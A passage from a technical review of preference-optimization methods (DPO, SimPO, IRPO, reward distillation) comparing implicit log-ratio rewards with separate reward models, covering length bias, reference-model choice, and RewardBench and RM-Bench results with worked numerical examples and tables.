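For a vocabulary of 32,000, log V is 10.4, so each token adds 10.4β to the score and subtracts β times its negative log-probability. Even a token with probability 0.001 under the policy raises the score by 3.5β, so the score favours long responses almost regardless of their content.

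The two references also lead to different training objectives. With the same constant for every response, the KL penalty is an entropy bonus up to a constant. With equal token probabilities, it becomes

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · H(π) + β log V · (average length of the policy's responses)

so the objective charges the policy for every token it writes. The charge seems to contradict the score's preference for long responses, but both follow from the same formula. This reference makes a long response extremely rare. If the policy writes it anyway, despite the charge, the score attributes that to a high reward.

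With a constant reference, the plain score favors short responses. If all responses had the same reward, the optimal policy under an entropy bonus would give each of them the same probability. Nearly all possible responses have the maximum length, because every additional token multiplies their number by 32,000, so this policy would almost always write at maximum length. A real language model instead spreads its probability over many lengths, which leaves each long response with a tiny probability and therefore a low reward under the plain score.

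### How averaging and a reference correct for length

Suppose a policy assigns an average log-probability of −0.5 per token to a 20-token response and −0.4 to a 60-token response. Their total log-probabilities are −10 and −24. The table compares five scores with β = 1.

| Score | 20-token response | 60-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −10 | −24 |
| Sum with a reference of equal token probabilities (V = 32,000) | 197.5 | 598.4 |
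| Average log-probability | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Log-ratio, if the reference gives −11 and −27 | +1 | +3 |
| Log-ratio, if the reference gives −12 and −22 | +2 | −2 |

The short response has the higher total log-probability, and the long one has the higher average per token. The log-ratio can favor either, depending on the reference model. If the reference log-probabilities are −11 for the short response and −27 for the long one, the log-ratio favors the long response because the policy has raised its log-probability more. If they are −12 and −22, it favors the short response because the policy has raised that response's log-probability and lowered the long one's.

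A reference model thus corrects for the length and difficulty of each response. Suppose an answer contains a rare surname that lowers its log-probability by 8 under both the policy and the reference. The log-ratio doesn't change, because the two reductions cancel. But if the answer has 20 tokens, its average log-probability falls by 0.4, although the surname may be correct. Dividing by length adjusts only for length, so it works well only if the responses' tokens are about equally predictable.

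Averaging also rewards padding with predictable tokens. Adding 20 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.1, to the 20-token response raises the average from −0.5 to −0.3, even though the sum falls from −10 to −12. DPO's log-ratio rises only if the policy assigns the added tokens a higher total probability than the reference does.

Still, training on the plain sum without a reference causes a worse problem. It tends to make responses longer, even though the sum favours short ones. Suppose that every token has a log-probability of −1, the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200. At β = 0.1, the preferred response starts 10 points behind, and the pair's σ factor is 0.99995. If the lengths are swapped, the preferred response starts 10 points ahead, and the factor is 0.00005. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose preferred response is longer, and to get these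 right the model has to raise the probabilities of long responses in general. When Liu and colleagues trained a Mistral model this way, its responses averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 after DPO.

DPO avoids this at the start of training, because a reference equal to the starting model gives every pair a factor of 0.5. SimPO avoids it by averaging, which ties the two scores in the example. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability under the trained model. The correlation was 0.82 for training on summed log-probabilities, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. On this measure, dividing by length removes more of the bias than the reference does. They note that the correlation doesn't fully determine response length, since DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

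Dividing by length makes it harder to score parts of a response. A token's DPO score doesn't depend on what comes later, but in SimPO each token contributes (β/|y|) times its log-probability, so the same token after the same preceding text counts three times as much in a 20-token response as in a 60-token one. Rafailov and colleagues derived an interpretation of DPO's token scores as credit, but it doesn't apply to SimPO.

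### The prompt offset without a reference

Removing the reference does not make scores comparable across prompts. Suppose one prompt has 2 good answers and another has 100, all one token long and with the same reward. The optimal policy under an entropy bonus divides its probability evenly among them. With β at 1, each answer scores −0.69 on the first prompt and −4.61 on the second. Averaging over tokens doesn't change these scores, because each answer has only one token. The scores differ only because the second prompt has more good answers. A log-ratio against a reference that also divides its probability evenly among those answers would be zero on both prompts.

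For the plain score, the offset is β log Z(x), and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes the level of the scores, as it does in DPO. SimPO's score has an offset too, but the division by length makes it less simple. If s(x,y) is the SimPO score, then π(y|x) = exp(|y| s(x,y)/β), and normalization requires

Σ_y exp(|y| s(x,y)/β) = 1

Take any reward function r and look for an offset f(x) such that r(x,y) − f(x) meets this condition. If responses have a maximum length, the sum is finite. It falls continuously from infinity towards zero as f(x) increases, so it equals 1 for exactly one value. Every class of rewards that differ by a prompt offset therefore contains exactly one SimPO score. The matching policy is

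π(y|x) = exp(|y| (r(x,y) − f(x))/β)

A small example with β = 1 uses the earlier rewards, but gives the three responses different lengths. The offset f(x) is 1.249.

| Response | Tokens | Reward | Policy probability | SimPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.287 | −1.249 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.608 | −0.249 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.106 | −0.749 |

The scores rank the responses correctly, but the policy writes A, the worst one, almost three times as often as C. Even a policy whose SimPO scores rank responses perfectly can produce a worse response more often than a better one, because sampling depends on the total log-probability and the score depends on the average per token. Removing the reference fully aligns the score with generation only when the responses are the same length.

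DPO's optimal policy multiplies a fixed reference by exp(r/β). SimPO's policy can't be written this way with any fixed reference, because its exponent also multiplies the reward by |y|. The effect of a reward increase on a response's probability therefore depends on the response's length as well as β. At β = 2 and with f(x) held fixed, raising the reward of a 20-token response by 0.1 multiplies its probability by 2.7. For a 200-token response, the same increase multiplies it by about 22,000.

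One can also put the average log-probability into the reinforcement learning objective, as Çağatan and Akgün did in their experiments, and maximize the average of r(x,y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x). Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) (log π(y|x) + 1) + an offset that depends only on x

This differs from SimPO's score by β/|y|, which doesn't cancel when two responses have different lengths. At β = 2, this difference is 0.1 for a 20-token response and 0.01 for a 200-token one, so SimPO's score is a close approximation for long responses but less accurate for short ones.

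### Why the target margin breaks the Bradley–Terry reading

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer the first response and the probability that they prefer the second add up to 1. With SimPO's margin γ, they add up to less than 1. For example, if two responses have equal scores and γ is 1, the formula gives each a probability of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 of being preferred, for a total of about 0.54.

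Meng and colleagues mention that statisticians call such a margin a home advantage. In sport, the home team is known before the match, so the two teams' chances of winning still add up to 1. But SimPO subtracts γ from the score of whichever response was preferred, which isn't known until the judgment is made.

The margin γ also distorts the score gaps. Suppose that a policy can fit each pair freely and that people choose one response over another 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of 0.49, but with γ = 1 the loss is lowest at 0.87. At 95%, the gaps are 2.94 and 3.90. Because the distortion varies, the gaps for different pairs are no longer consistent with one another. For example, if three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the loss with γ = 1 is lowest at a gap of 0.89 between the first and second and 0.89 between the second and third. Those add up to 1.78,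 but the loss for the first and third is lowest at 1.65, so no set of scores minimizes the loss on all three pairs.

This matters when converting a score gap into a preference probability. It matters less for ranking, since the gap that minimizes the loss for a single pair still has the right sign. For the many pairs with only one judgment, γ mainly keeps their weight high for longer.

DPO has a margin of its own, as Meng and colleagues show by rearranging its loss:

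−log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) − γ_ref ), where γ_ref = β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x)

Here the margin γ_ref is the difference between two numbers, one for each response, so it would change sign if people had chosen the other response. The probabilities of the two possible choices therefore add up to 1, and the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Çağatan and Akgün regard SimPO's γ as a fixed substitute for this varying margin. In DPO training of a small Pythia model, they found that the reference's log-odds, averaged over each batch, stayed within a fairly narrow range, though batch averages can hide large differences between individual pairs. The sign is also a problem for this view, because SimPO's positive margin makes the loss harder to satisfy, whereas a negative one makes it easier. Çağatan and Akgün expect the reference's margin to be slightly negative, and the SFT model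 that Kim and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback gave the preferred responses average log-odds of −38.6, a margin of −3.9 at β = 0.1. Part of that figure may reflect differences in length, which SimPO handles separately.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, replace the constant with a margin learned from the data. They train a second network, a discriminator, to estimate the probability d(x,y) that a response comes from the preferred rather than the rejected half of the dataset. Without length normalization, the margin for a pair is

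β log[ d(x,y_w)/(1 − d(x,y_w)) ] − β log[ d(x,y_l)/(1 − d(x,y_l)) ]

This is again a difference between two scores, one for each response, so it changes sign when the labels are swapped, and the Bradley–Terry model holds again. Jang and colleagues classify their method as reference-free, but d/(1 − d) has the same place in the loss as π_ref has in DPO. The score that fits the preferences is β log π(y|x) − β log[d/(1 − d)], so computing it requires both the policy and the discriminator.

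## The case for training a separate reward model

SimPO and ORPO, like the methods that choose a better reference, still score a response by the probabilities of its tokens. Some researchers think this makes a poor reward model whatever the reference is, and that anyone who needs reward scores should train an explicit reward model. Their main evidence comes from experiments that train both kinds of reward model on the same preference pairs and then compare how well they rank responses that were not in the training data.

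### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit reward models using three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference datasets (UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogues or Arena) and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs, which is practically a tie, and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets.

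A new dataset usually changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues ran two further experiments with Gemma-2B to change one at a time. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They changed the responses by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts but having two Llama 3 8B models write new responses, which GPT-4 judged. The explicit reward model did better in both cases.

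Across all five settings, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by a mean of 3% and a maximum of 7%. A win counts the same whatever its margin, so the win rate above 90% reflects a consistent gap rather than a large one.

Even a small gap can matter when the scores feed back into training. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, using either reward model to rank new responses to prompts outside the original preference data. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4.

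| Reward model | Before DPO | After DPO | After one further round | After two further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Nearly all of the difference appeared in the first additional round, when rankings from the explicit reward model added 3.5 points, compared with 0.9 for rankings from the implicit reward.

### Two ways to read a score from the same network

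Razin and colleagues looked for the cause of this gap. The network behind either kind of reward model turns any text into a vector of numbers, h, called its hidden representation. The explicit model's linear layer multiplies the representation of the prompt and complete response by a learned vector u:

r(x,y) = u · h(x,y)

The implicit reward uses the representation of the text before each token. A matrix with one row u_v for every token v in the vocabulary turns it into probabilities:

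log π(a_t|s_t₋₁) = u_{a_t} · h(s_t₋₁) − log Σ_v exp(u_v · h(s_t₋₁))

The explicit score depends on the response only through its final representation, while the implicit score also depends on each token's row in the unembedding matrix.

Other researchers had suggested a different cause. Training can raise the implicit reward of a correct answer only by raising its probability relative to the reference model. A DPO model might therefore have to learn to generate correct answers as well as recognize them, and for many problems, generating a correct answer is much harder than checking one.

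Razin and colleagues prove that a model can recognize correct answers without being likely to generate them. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answers to a prompt a combined probability p. We can make a new model by multiplying the probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β) and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. Its implicit reward is then δ higher for every correct answer than for any incorrect one, but the combined probability of the correct answers is at most p · exp(δ/β). If p is 10⁻¹² and δ/β is 10, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the new model will almost never produce a correct answer.

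The proof is less reassuring for large gaps. When δ/β is 30 (a gap of 3 at β = 0.1), the same construction would make correct answers about eleven times as probable as incorrect ones. But ranking requires only a positive gap, and preference data compare only a few of the possible responses.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 ten-vertex graphs, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly, and the explicit reward model ranked 98.0% correctly. Yet the implicit models, given one attempt per graph, generated no valid route for any of the 1,200 graphs. Yuan and colleagues had seen a milder gap between ranking and generation in mathematics, where their best scorer solved fewer problems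 than the model it was trained from.

### How training on one pair changes other scores

Razin and colleagues instead trace the gap to what a training step does to responses outside the pair. They simplify the problem by freezing the hidden representations, so that training changes only u in the explicit model and only the token matrix in the implicit one. After a small step on the pair (y_w, y_l), the explicit score of another response y′ to a prompt x′ changes by

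η g · h(x′,y′) · (h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l))

where η is the learning rate and g is the weight σ(r(x,y_l) − r(x,y_w)). The score rises if the representation of y′ aligns better with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. The words themselves don't matter if the network represents their meaning similarly.

The formula for the implicit reward compares every token of y′ with every token of y_w and y_l. For a token a′ that follows the text s′ in y′, and a token a that follows s in a training response, the similarity of the two preceding texts, h(s′) · h(s), has the coefficient

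ρ = [1 if a′ = a, otherwise 0] − π(a′|s) − π(a|s′) + Σ_v π(v|s) π(v|s′)

The change in the score is η g β² times the total of these products for y_w minus the total for y_l. If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive. If they differ but each would be plausible in the other's place, as synonyms often are, ρ is likely to be negative. A step that rewards one wording can therefore lower the score of another wording with the same meaning.

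Suppose a model answers a question with one token, giving "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.3, and "sure" and "never" 0.1 each. People prefer "yes" to "no". Suppose also that the explicit reward model represents each answer as a single number, 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. One training step on this preference pair changes the scores as follows, apart from a positive factor that is the same within each column.

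| Answer | Change in explicit score | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | +2 | +0.8 |
| sure | +2 | −0.2 |
| no | −2 | −1.2 |
| never | −2 | −0.2 |

The explicit model extends the preference to "sure" and "never". The implicit reward lowers both by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. Under these assumptions, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% throughout training, counting a tie as half correct. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if its representations separate good answers from bad ones.

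Changing the reference would change only the weight g, so the dependence on tokens would remain. The 50% figure could change, though. Unseen tokens tie in the proof because the reference is the starting model. With another reference they might not tie, but the preference pairs would still have no effect on their order.

These proofs assume frozen representations, and the 50% result also assumes one-token responses. But Razin and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained all the parameters on longer responses. One experiment used statements that a model could agree or disagree with, and the preferred responses always agreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On reworded responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

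An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, probably in part because of the choice of words. Both reworded agreements begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training responses but none of the preferred ones. Training would therefore have lowered the probability of "My" as a first word. The result illustrates a reliance on tokens, but other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 50%.

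### Accuracy by type of change

Razin and colleagues then trained six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data, using either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased UltraFeedback's test responses and translated them into French and Spanish, which changed their wording but largely preserved their meaning. Other tests covered subjects different from those in the training data. The table gives ranking accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models and three training runs of each.

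| Training data | Test data | Change | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Wording | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | Wording | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | Wording | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, mathematics | Subject | 51.3 | 73.7 |
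| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Subject | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, code | Subject | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | None | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, mathematics | Wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | Subject | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, code | Subject | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model whenever the wording changed. On code, it was more accurate whichever dataset it was trained on. On RewardBench's mathematics, the result depended on the training data. The implicit reward was 22 points more accurate after training on UltraFeedback, but 47 points less accurate after training on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues classify the RewardMATH case as a change of wording because the training and test data both contain mathematics. This is a looser use of the term than for paraphrases,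 since the test pairs come from a different dataset.

The theory predicts that the explicit model will have no special advantage when the subject changes, but it does not predict that the implicit reward will do better. Razin and colleagues leave this for future work.

On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, Razin and colleagues found the explicit model ahead in every run, whereas Lin and colleagues found a near tie on familiar data. Razin and colleagues suggest that ordinary test responses resemble a change of wording because they cover familiar kinds of content in new words, but that should apply to the earlier study too. The size of the training set may matter, because 2,000 pairs contain far fewer ways of expressing a preference than the full dataset.

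Razin and colleagues also trained unusually far, running five epochs until the average loss on the UltraFeedback pairs was below 0.04. For a single pair, a loss of 0.04 means a reward gap of 3.2, which at their β of 0.01 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 320. Published DPO models may not behave like policies trained this far, but for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the pattern held at higher and lower values of β and of the learning rate.

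They used the same model to test two other explanations. The first was that the explicit model sees only the representation of the complete response, while the implicit reward depends on every intermediate one. To test this, they trained an explicit model on the average of all the response's representations. The second was that the reference model mattered, so they trained an implicit model without one, using log π(y|x) as the reward. Neither change altered the pattern. They varied the reference only by removing it, not by replacing it with a different model.

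A third kind of reward model is given the prompt and response, followed by a question asking whether the answer is correct, and its reward is the probability that the language model assigns to "Yes". Its accuracy was 71.4% on UltraFeedback's test pairs and averaged 66.6% over the three reworded versions, close to the explicit model's 75.2% and 66.5%. This reward is also a token probability, but of a judgment of the response rather than of the response's own words. Using probabilities as rewards therefore does not by itself cause the weakness.

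Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, the explicit model's gaps were larger relative to the overall spread of its scores (1.01, against 0.81 for the implicit model). Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that small gaps slow reinforcement learning, because a policy gains little reward by moving from one response to another. The explicit model may therefore provide a better training signal even where both models rank responses equally well.

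### Objections to the form of the implicit reward

Other criticisms of DPO concern the policy that its log-ratio formula produces. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) define an ideal policy as one whose probabilities match people's choices. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ two-thirds of the time, the ideal policy produces y₁ twice as often as y₂. They then consider a reference model that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. A good training method should preserve the model's behavior on the first group of prompts and improve it on the second.

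They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, DPO can't do both, and neither can any other loss that depends only on how the policy's ratios to the reference compare. For example, suppose the ideal probabilities of three responses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reference already has them. At β = 1, DPO's optimal policy squares these numbers and rescales them, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At β = 0.1, the first response gets 99.95%. This happens because DPO uses preferences to move the policy away from the reference, even when the reference already reflects them.

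This change suits someone who wants the best response as often as possible, but not someone who wants varied output. The implicit reward isn't at fault, because at β = 1 the scores in this example are 0.27, −0.43 and −1.53, and their differences give exactly the right preference probabilities.

The replacement that Hu and colleagues propose has no separate reward model either, despite its name. One version of their loss is

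log(1 + π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x)) + λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The left-hand term equals −log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)), which is CPO's comparison term with β set to 1. The other term trains the policy on the reference's responses to keep it close to the reference. With λ near zero, the matching reward is therefore the plain log-probability, as in CPO. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method had higher win rates than DPO. Those win rates were based on generated text, so they don't show whether the new score ranks responses better than a log-ratio.

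*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, offers a better argument for a separate reward model. It proves that DPO and RLHF can end at different policies, even if RLHF uses the true reward, when training is limited in which policies it can reach. Such limits include the network's capacity, early stopping and weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. RLHF averages over the policy's own responses and DPO over those in the dataset, so they can lead to different policies when neither can reach the optimum they share. In an experiment with three responses, the two methods' policies matched without a penalty on the policy and diverged as the penalty increased.

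In RLHF, developers fit the reward model before they train the policy, so stopping the policy early doesn't change the reward scores. In DPO, the same parameters determine both the policy and the reward, so anything that restrains the policy also distorts the reward. A separate reward model has its own constraints, but a developer can choose them to make its scores accurate.

### Fitting the log-ratio to an explicit reward

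Reward distillation combines the two approaches. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* first trains an explicit model on the preference pairs, and then fits the policy's log-ratios to its scores. For two responses to the same prompt, the loss is the squared difference between the explicit reward gap and the implicit one:

( [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] − [β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))] )²

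This loss gives each pair a finite target, which DPO lacks for pairs with only one judgment. If the explicit reward gap is 2 and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy's log-odds exceed the reference's by exactly 20.

Distillation doesn't need human judgments of the response pairs, because the explicit reward model supplies the training target. The paper proves that if the pairs are diverse enough, distillation has the same optimum as the RLHF objective for that reward. Developers can score all the pairs once before policy training, and the reward model can be a different size from the policy.

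Unlabelled pairs might also help with the weakness that Razin and colleagues found, since a developer could include paraphrases and translations and let the explicit model score them, though the paper does not report this as a result. Distillation also copies the explicit model's mistakes. To limit this, the paper's method trains the policy against a family of plausible reward models and maximizes the improvement under the least favourable one, which amounts to adding another KL term to the loss. The distilled policies performed about as well as those from DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

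A policy distilled from an explicit reward model still has an implicit reward, which approximates the explicit reward only when the log-ratio uses the same reference model as the distillation loss.

### How far the gap depends on the test

Some results favor the implicit reward over a separate reward model, including several from the code and mathematics tests by Razin and colleagues. Implicit rewards also scored higher than explicit ones on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and differences in style, and in the DICE experiments the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than explicit models did. Lin and colleagues worked mainly on chat, instruction following and summarization, and list code and reasoning among the subjects they did not cover, so their win rate above 90% doesn't contradict the results on code.

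A newer benchmark also favours explicit models. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The log-ratio of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO, scored against its SFT model, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while four explicit models of similar size ranked 61.9% to 70.0% correctly. In picking the best of several responses, the log-ratio was right 31.1% of the time and the four explicit models 38.2% to 49.2%. These published models come from different developers who used different training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the form of the reward and how much to the quality of the data. The results still suggest that someone choosing among existing models would do better with one of those four than with this log-ratio.

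Razin and colleagues convincingly explain why paraphrasing hurts the implicit reward. But nobody has explained why the implicit reward does better on code, or why its accuracy on the same mathematics test fell from 73.7% to 51.5% when the training data changed from chat to mathematics. The effect of the reference model is also an open question, because none of these comparisons included a stronger or more compatible one.

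## Does a DPO model have to be scored against its training reference?

Lin, Razin and their colleagues trained the DPO models they tested, so they knew which reference to use. Benchmark builders mostly score models that others trained, and they can't always find out what the reference was. This would hardly matter if the score worked as well without a reference.

A benchmark for reward models usually pairs a better and a worse response to the same prompt and counts how often the better one scores higher. For DPO models, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced RewardBench, scores each response by log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This score omits β and β log Z(x), which don't affect the ranking, but omitting π_ref as well can change which response scores higher.

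Running a second model takes more GPU memory, but a benchmark can avoid that by running the two models one after the other. It is harder to deal with developers not documenting which reference model they used. Lambert and colleagues give the examples of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models, whose developers say only that they used DPO. The reference could have been the pretrained model or an unreleased SFT model.

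### Setting the reference probability to 1

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set π_ref(y|x) to 1 for every response when the reference is unavailable. Reward Auditor adopted the same convention in 2025. The score is then the plain log-probability. By the change-of-reference identity, this equals the log-ratio score plus another term:

β log π(y|x) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log π_ref(y|x)

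Setting the reference probability to 1 adds back the reference model's log-probability, which DPO training used as a baseline. This can reverse which of two responses scores higher.

Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous, and a refusal and a harmful answer have the same length. The reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −90 and the harmful answer −60. DPO training raises the refusal to −80 and lowers the harmful answer to −70. With β at 0.1, the log-ratio scores are 1 for the refusal and −1 for the harmful answer, which correspond to an 88% probability that people prefer the refusal. Without the reference, the scores are −8 and −7, so the harmful answer scores higher. Training has moved the policy in the right direction, but not far enough to make the refusal more probable than the harmful answer.

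### What DPO models lose on RewardBench

RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs in four sections. Chat mostly compares answers from stronger and weaker models. In Chat Hard, many of the rejected answers look good but respond to a slightly different instruction. Safety tests whether a scorer prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and a real answer when a harmless request sounds alarming. Reasoning compares correct and incorrect solutions to math and programming problems.

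Lambert and colleagues scored DPO models with and without a reference. Their table lists 14 models, although its caption mentions 10. Here are seven of the 14, with the average accuracy in percent and the change in each section when the reference is dropped.

| Model | With reference | Without reference | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
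| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 72.2 | 64.1 | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 70.4 | 62.4 | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |

Without a reference, the average fell for all 14 models, by 4.5 to 18 points. Safety fell by 10 to 49 points, while Reasoning stayed almost the same or improved. The models also became harder to tell apart, with averages ranging from 59.6 to 66.8, compared with 69.7 to 82.2 with a reference.

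The table gives changes rather than section scores. Adding the changes to the section scores elsewhere in the preprint gives only rough estimates, because the preprint's tables don't quite agree. Tulu 2 13B's section scores average 76.4, compared with 78.8 in the table above, and the difference is larger for Mixtral.

| Section | Range over 14 models with reference | Estimated range without reference |
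|---|---|---|
| Chat | 54–98 | 80–89 |
| Chat Hard | 47–70 | 34–52 |
| Safety | 53–82 | 34–47 |
| Reasoning | 68–90 | 71–94 |

In Chat and Safety, models that differed widely when scored against a reference were much alike when scored without one. This would be expected if the added term, β log π_ref(y|x), dominates the plain score. SFT models learn from similar text and probably assign high probability to similar responses, whereas the log-ratio isolates what each model learned from its preference data. The added term can easily be larger than the log-ratio term. Kim and colleagues' SFT model had average log-odds of −38.6 on UltraFeedback, while at β = 0.1 a log-ratio gap of 30 is enough for a 95% preference. Scoring the SFT models alone on the same pairs would test this explanation directly.

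Reasoning may be an exception because code makes up half of the section's score, and the correct and faulty programs often differ in only one or two tokens. Suppose the policy gives the correct token a log-probability of −1.0 and the faulty one −4.0, the reference gives them −1.2 and −4.1, and the other tokens make no difference. The plain score is 3.0 higher for the correct program, but the log-ratio is only 0.1 higher, because the reference also gives the faulty token a low probability. Scoring errors on other tokens can easily outweigh a gap of 0.1.

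Yuan and colleagues made a similar argument about mathematical solutions, where dropping the reference model also did little harm. Half of the Reasoning section's score should be read with more caution, because it comes from comparing reference solutions with incorrect ones written by a model. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that differences in format could reveal which solution is correct.

Scoring a DPO model against its training reference doesn't guarantee a good result either. On four older sets of preference data, Tulu 2 13B scored 49.5 with its reference, about the same as guessing, while the best explicit reward models scored around 75. Some explicit models had trained on data from the same sources, but the Starling models had not and still scored around 70. Lambert and colleagues don't explain why DPO models do poorly on these sets.

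### Wrong and undocumented references

Lambert and colleagues also tried scoring DPO models against a different but similar base model, and accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. They give no figures and don't name the models. The result is plausible, though, because small differences per token between two references add up over a long response.

On this evidence, scoring a DPO model against the wrong reference can be worse than using no reference. The plain log-probability includes the SFT model's information about which text is plausible. Dividing by an unrelated model's probability removes much of that information without cleanly isolating what DPO changed.

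The Qwen1.5 chat models may have been scored against the wrong reference in the main benchmark. With that reference, the 7-, 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions scored 54 to 62 in Chat, where most DPO models score above 85. The 0.5- and 4-billion-parameter versions scored 36 and 39, worse than guessing. Without a reference, the three larger versions gained 25 to 36 points, reaching about 87 to 89, level with the best of the other models. So their own probabilities ranked these chat responses well, and dividing by the reference's probabilities made the ranking worse.

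A mismatched reference might explain Qwen's results, since Qwen's developers didn't document the reference, but nobody has checked. Two facts count against a simple mismatch. The same Qwen models did well in other sections when scored with the reference, with 66 to 70 in Chat Hard and 86 to 90 in Reasoning, whereas an unrelated reference should have lowered their scores in every section. Mixtral's reference is also undocumented, yet Mixtral lost 6.4 points in Chat when scored without it, much like the models with known references.

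A partly wrong reference would fit better. Suppose Qwen's developers ran DPO against an SFT model and the benchmark used the pretrained model from which they had made it. The score would then be

β log(π/π_SFT) + β log(π_SFT/π_pretrained)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second measures what supervised fine-tuning changed, which might favor good answers in some sections and bad ones in others. Lambert and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen's results are uneven because the benchmark's prompts are unlike the models' training data. That would not by itself explain why removing the reference helps so much in Chat. Scoring the models against each of their earlier versions could help decide between these explanations, if Qwen's developers released them.

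For a model trained in several stages of DPO, the right reference for a benchmark may be the model from before the first stage.

### RM-Bench with and without the reference

RewardBench's Chat section inflates the scores of plain log-probability because many of the better responses come from stronger models, so a scorer can do well by recognizing their style. Liu, Yao and colleagues designed RM-Bench to prevent this. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response for most of its prompts, but an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers to dangerous requests.

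Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three "Easy" comparisons, and the incorrect response does in three "Hard" ones. The two styles match in the remaining three, which are labeled "Normal".

To test the reference, Liu, Yao and colleagues used 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 2.5 series. Its developers had trained a DPO model and an explicit reward model on each of four preference datasets, using 60,000 pairs from each. The reference was the Tulu 2 SFT model. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

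| Preference data | DPO with reference | Explicit reward model | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
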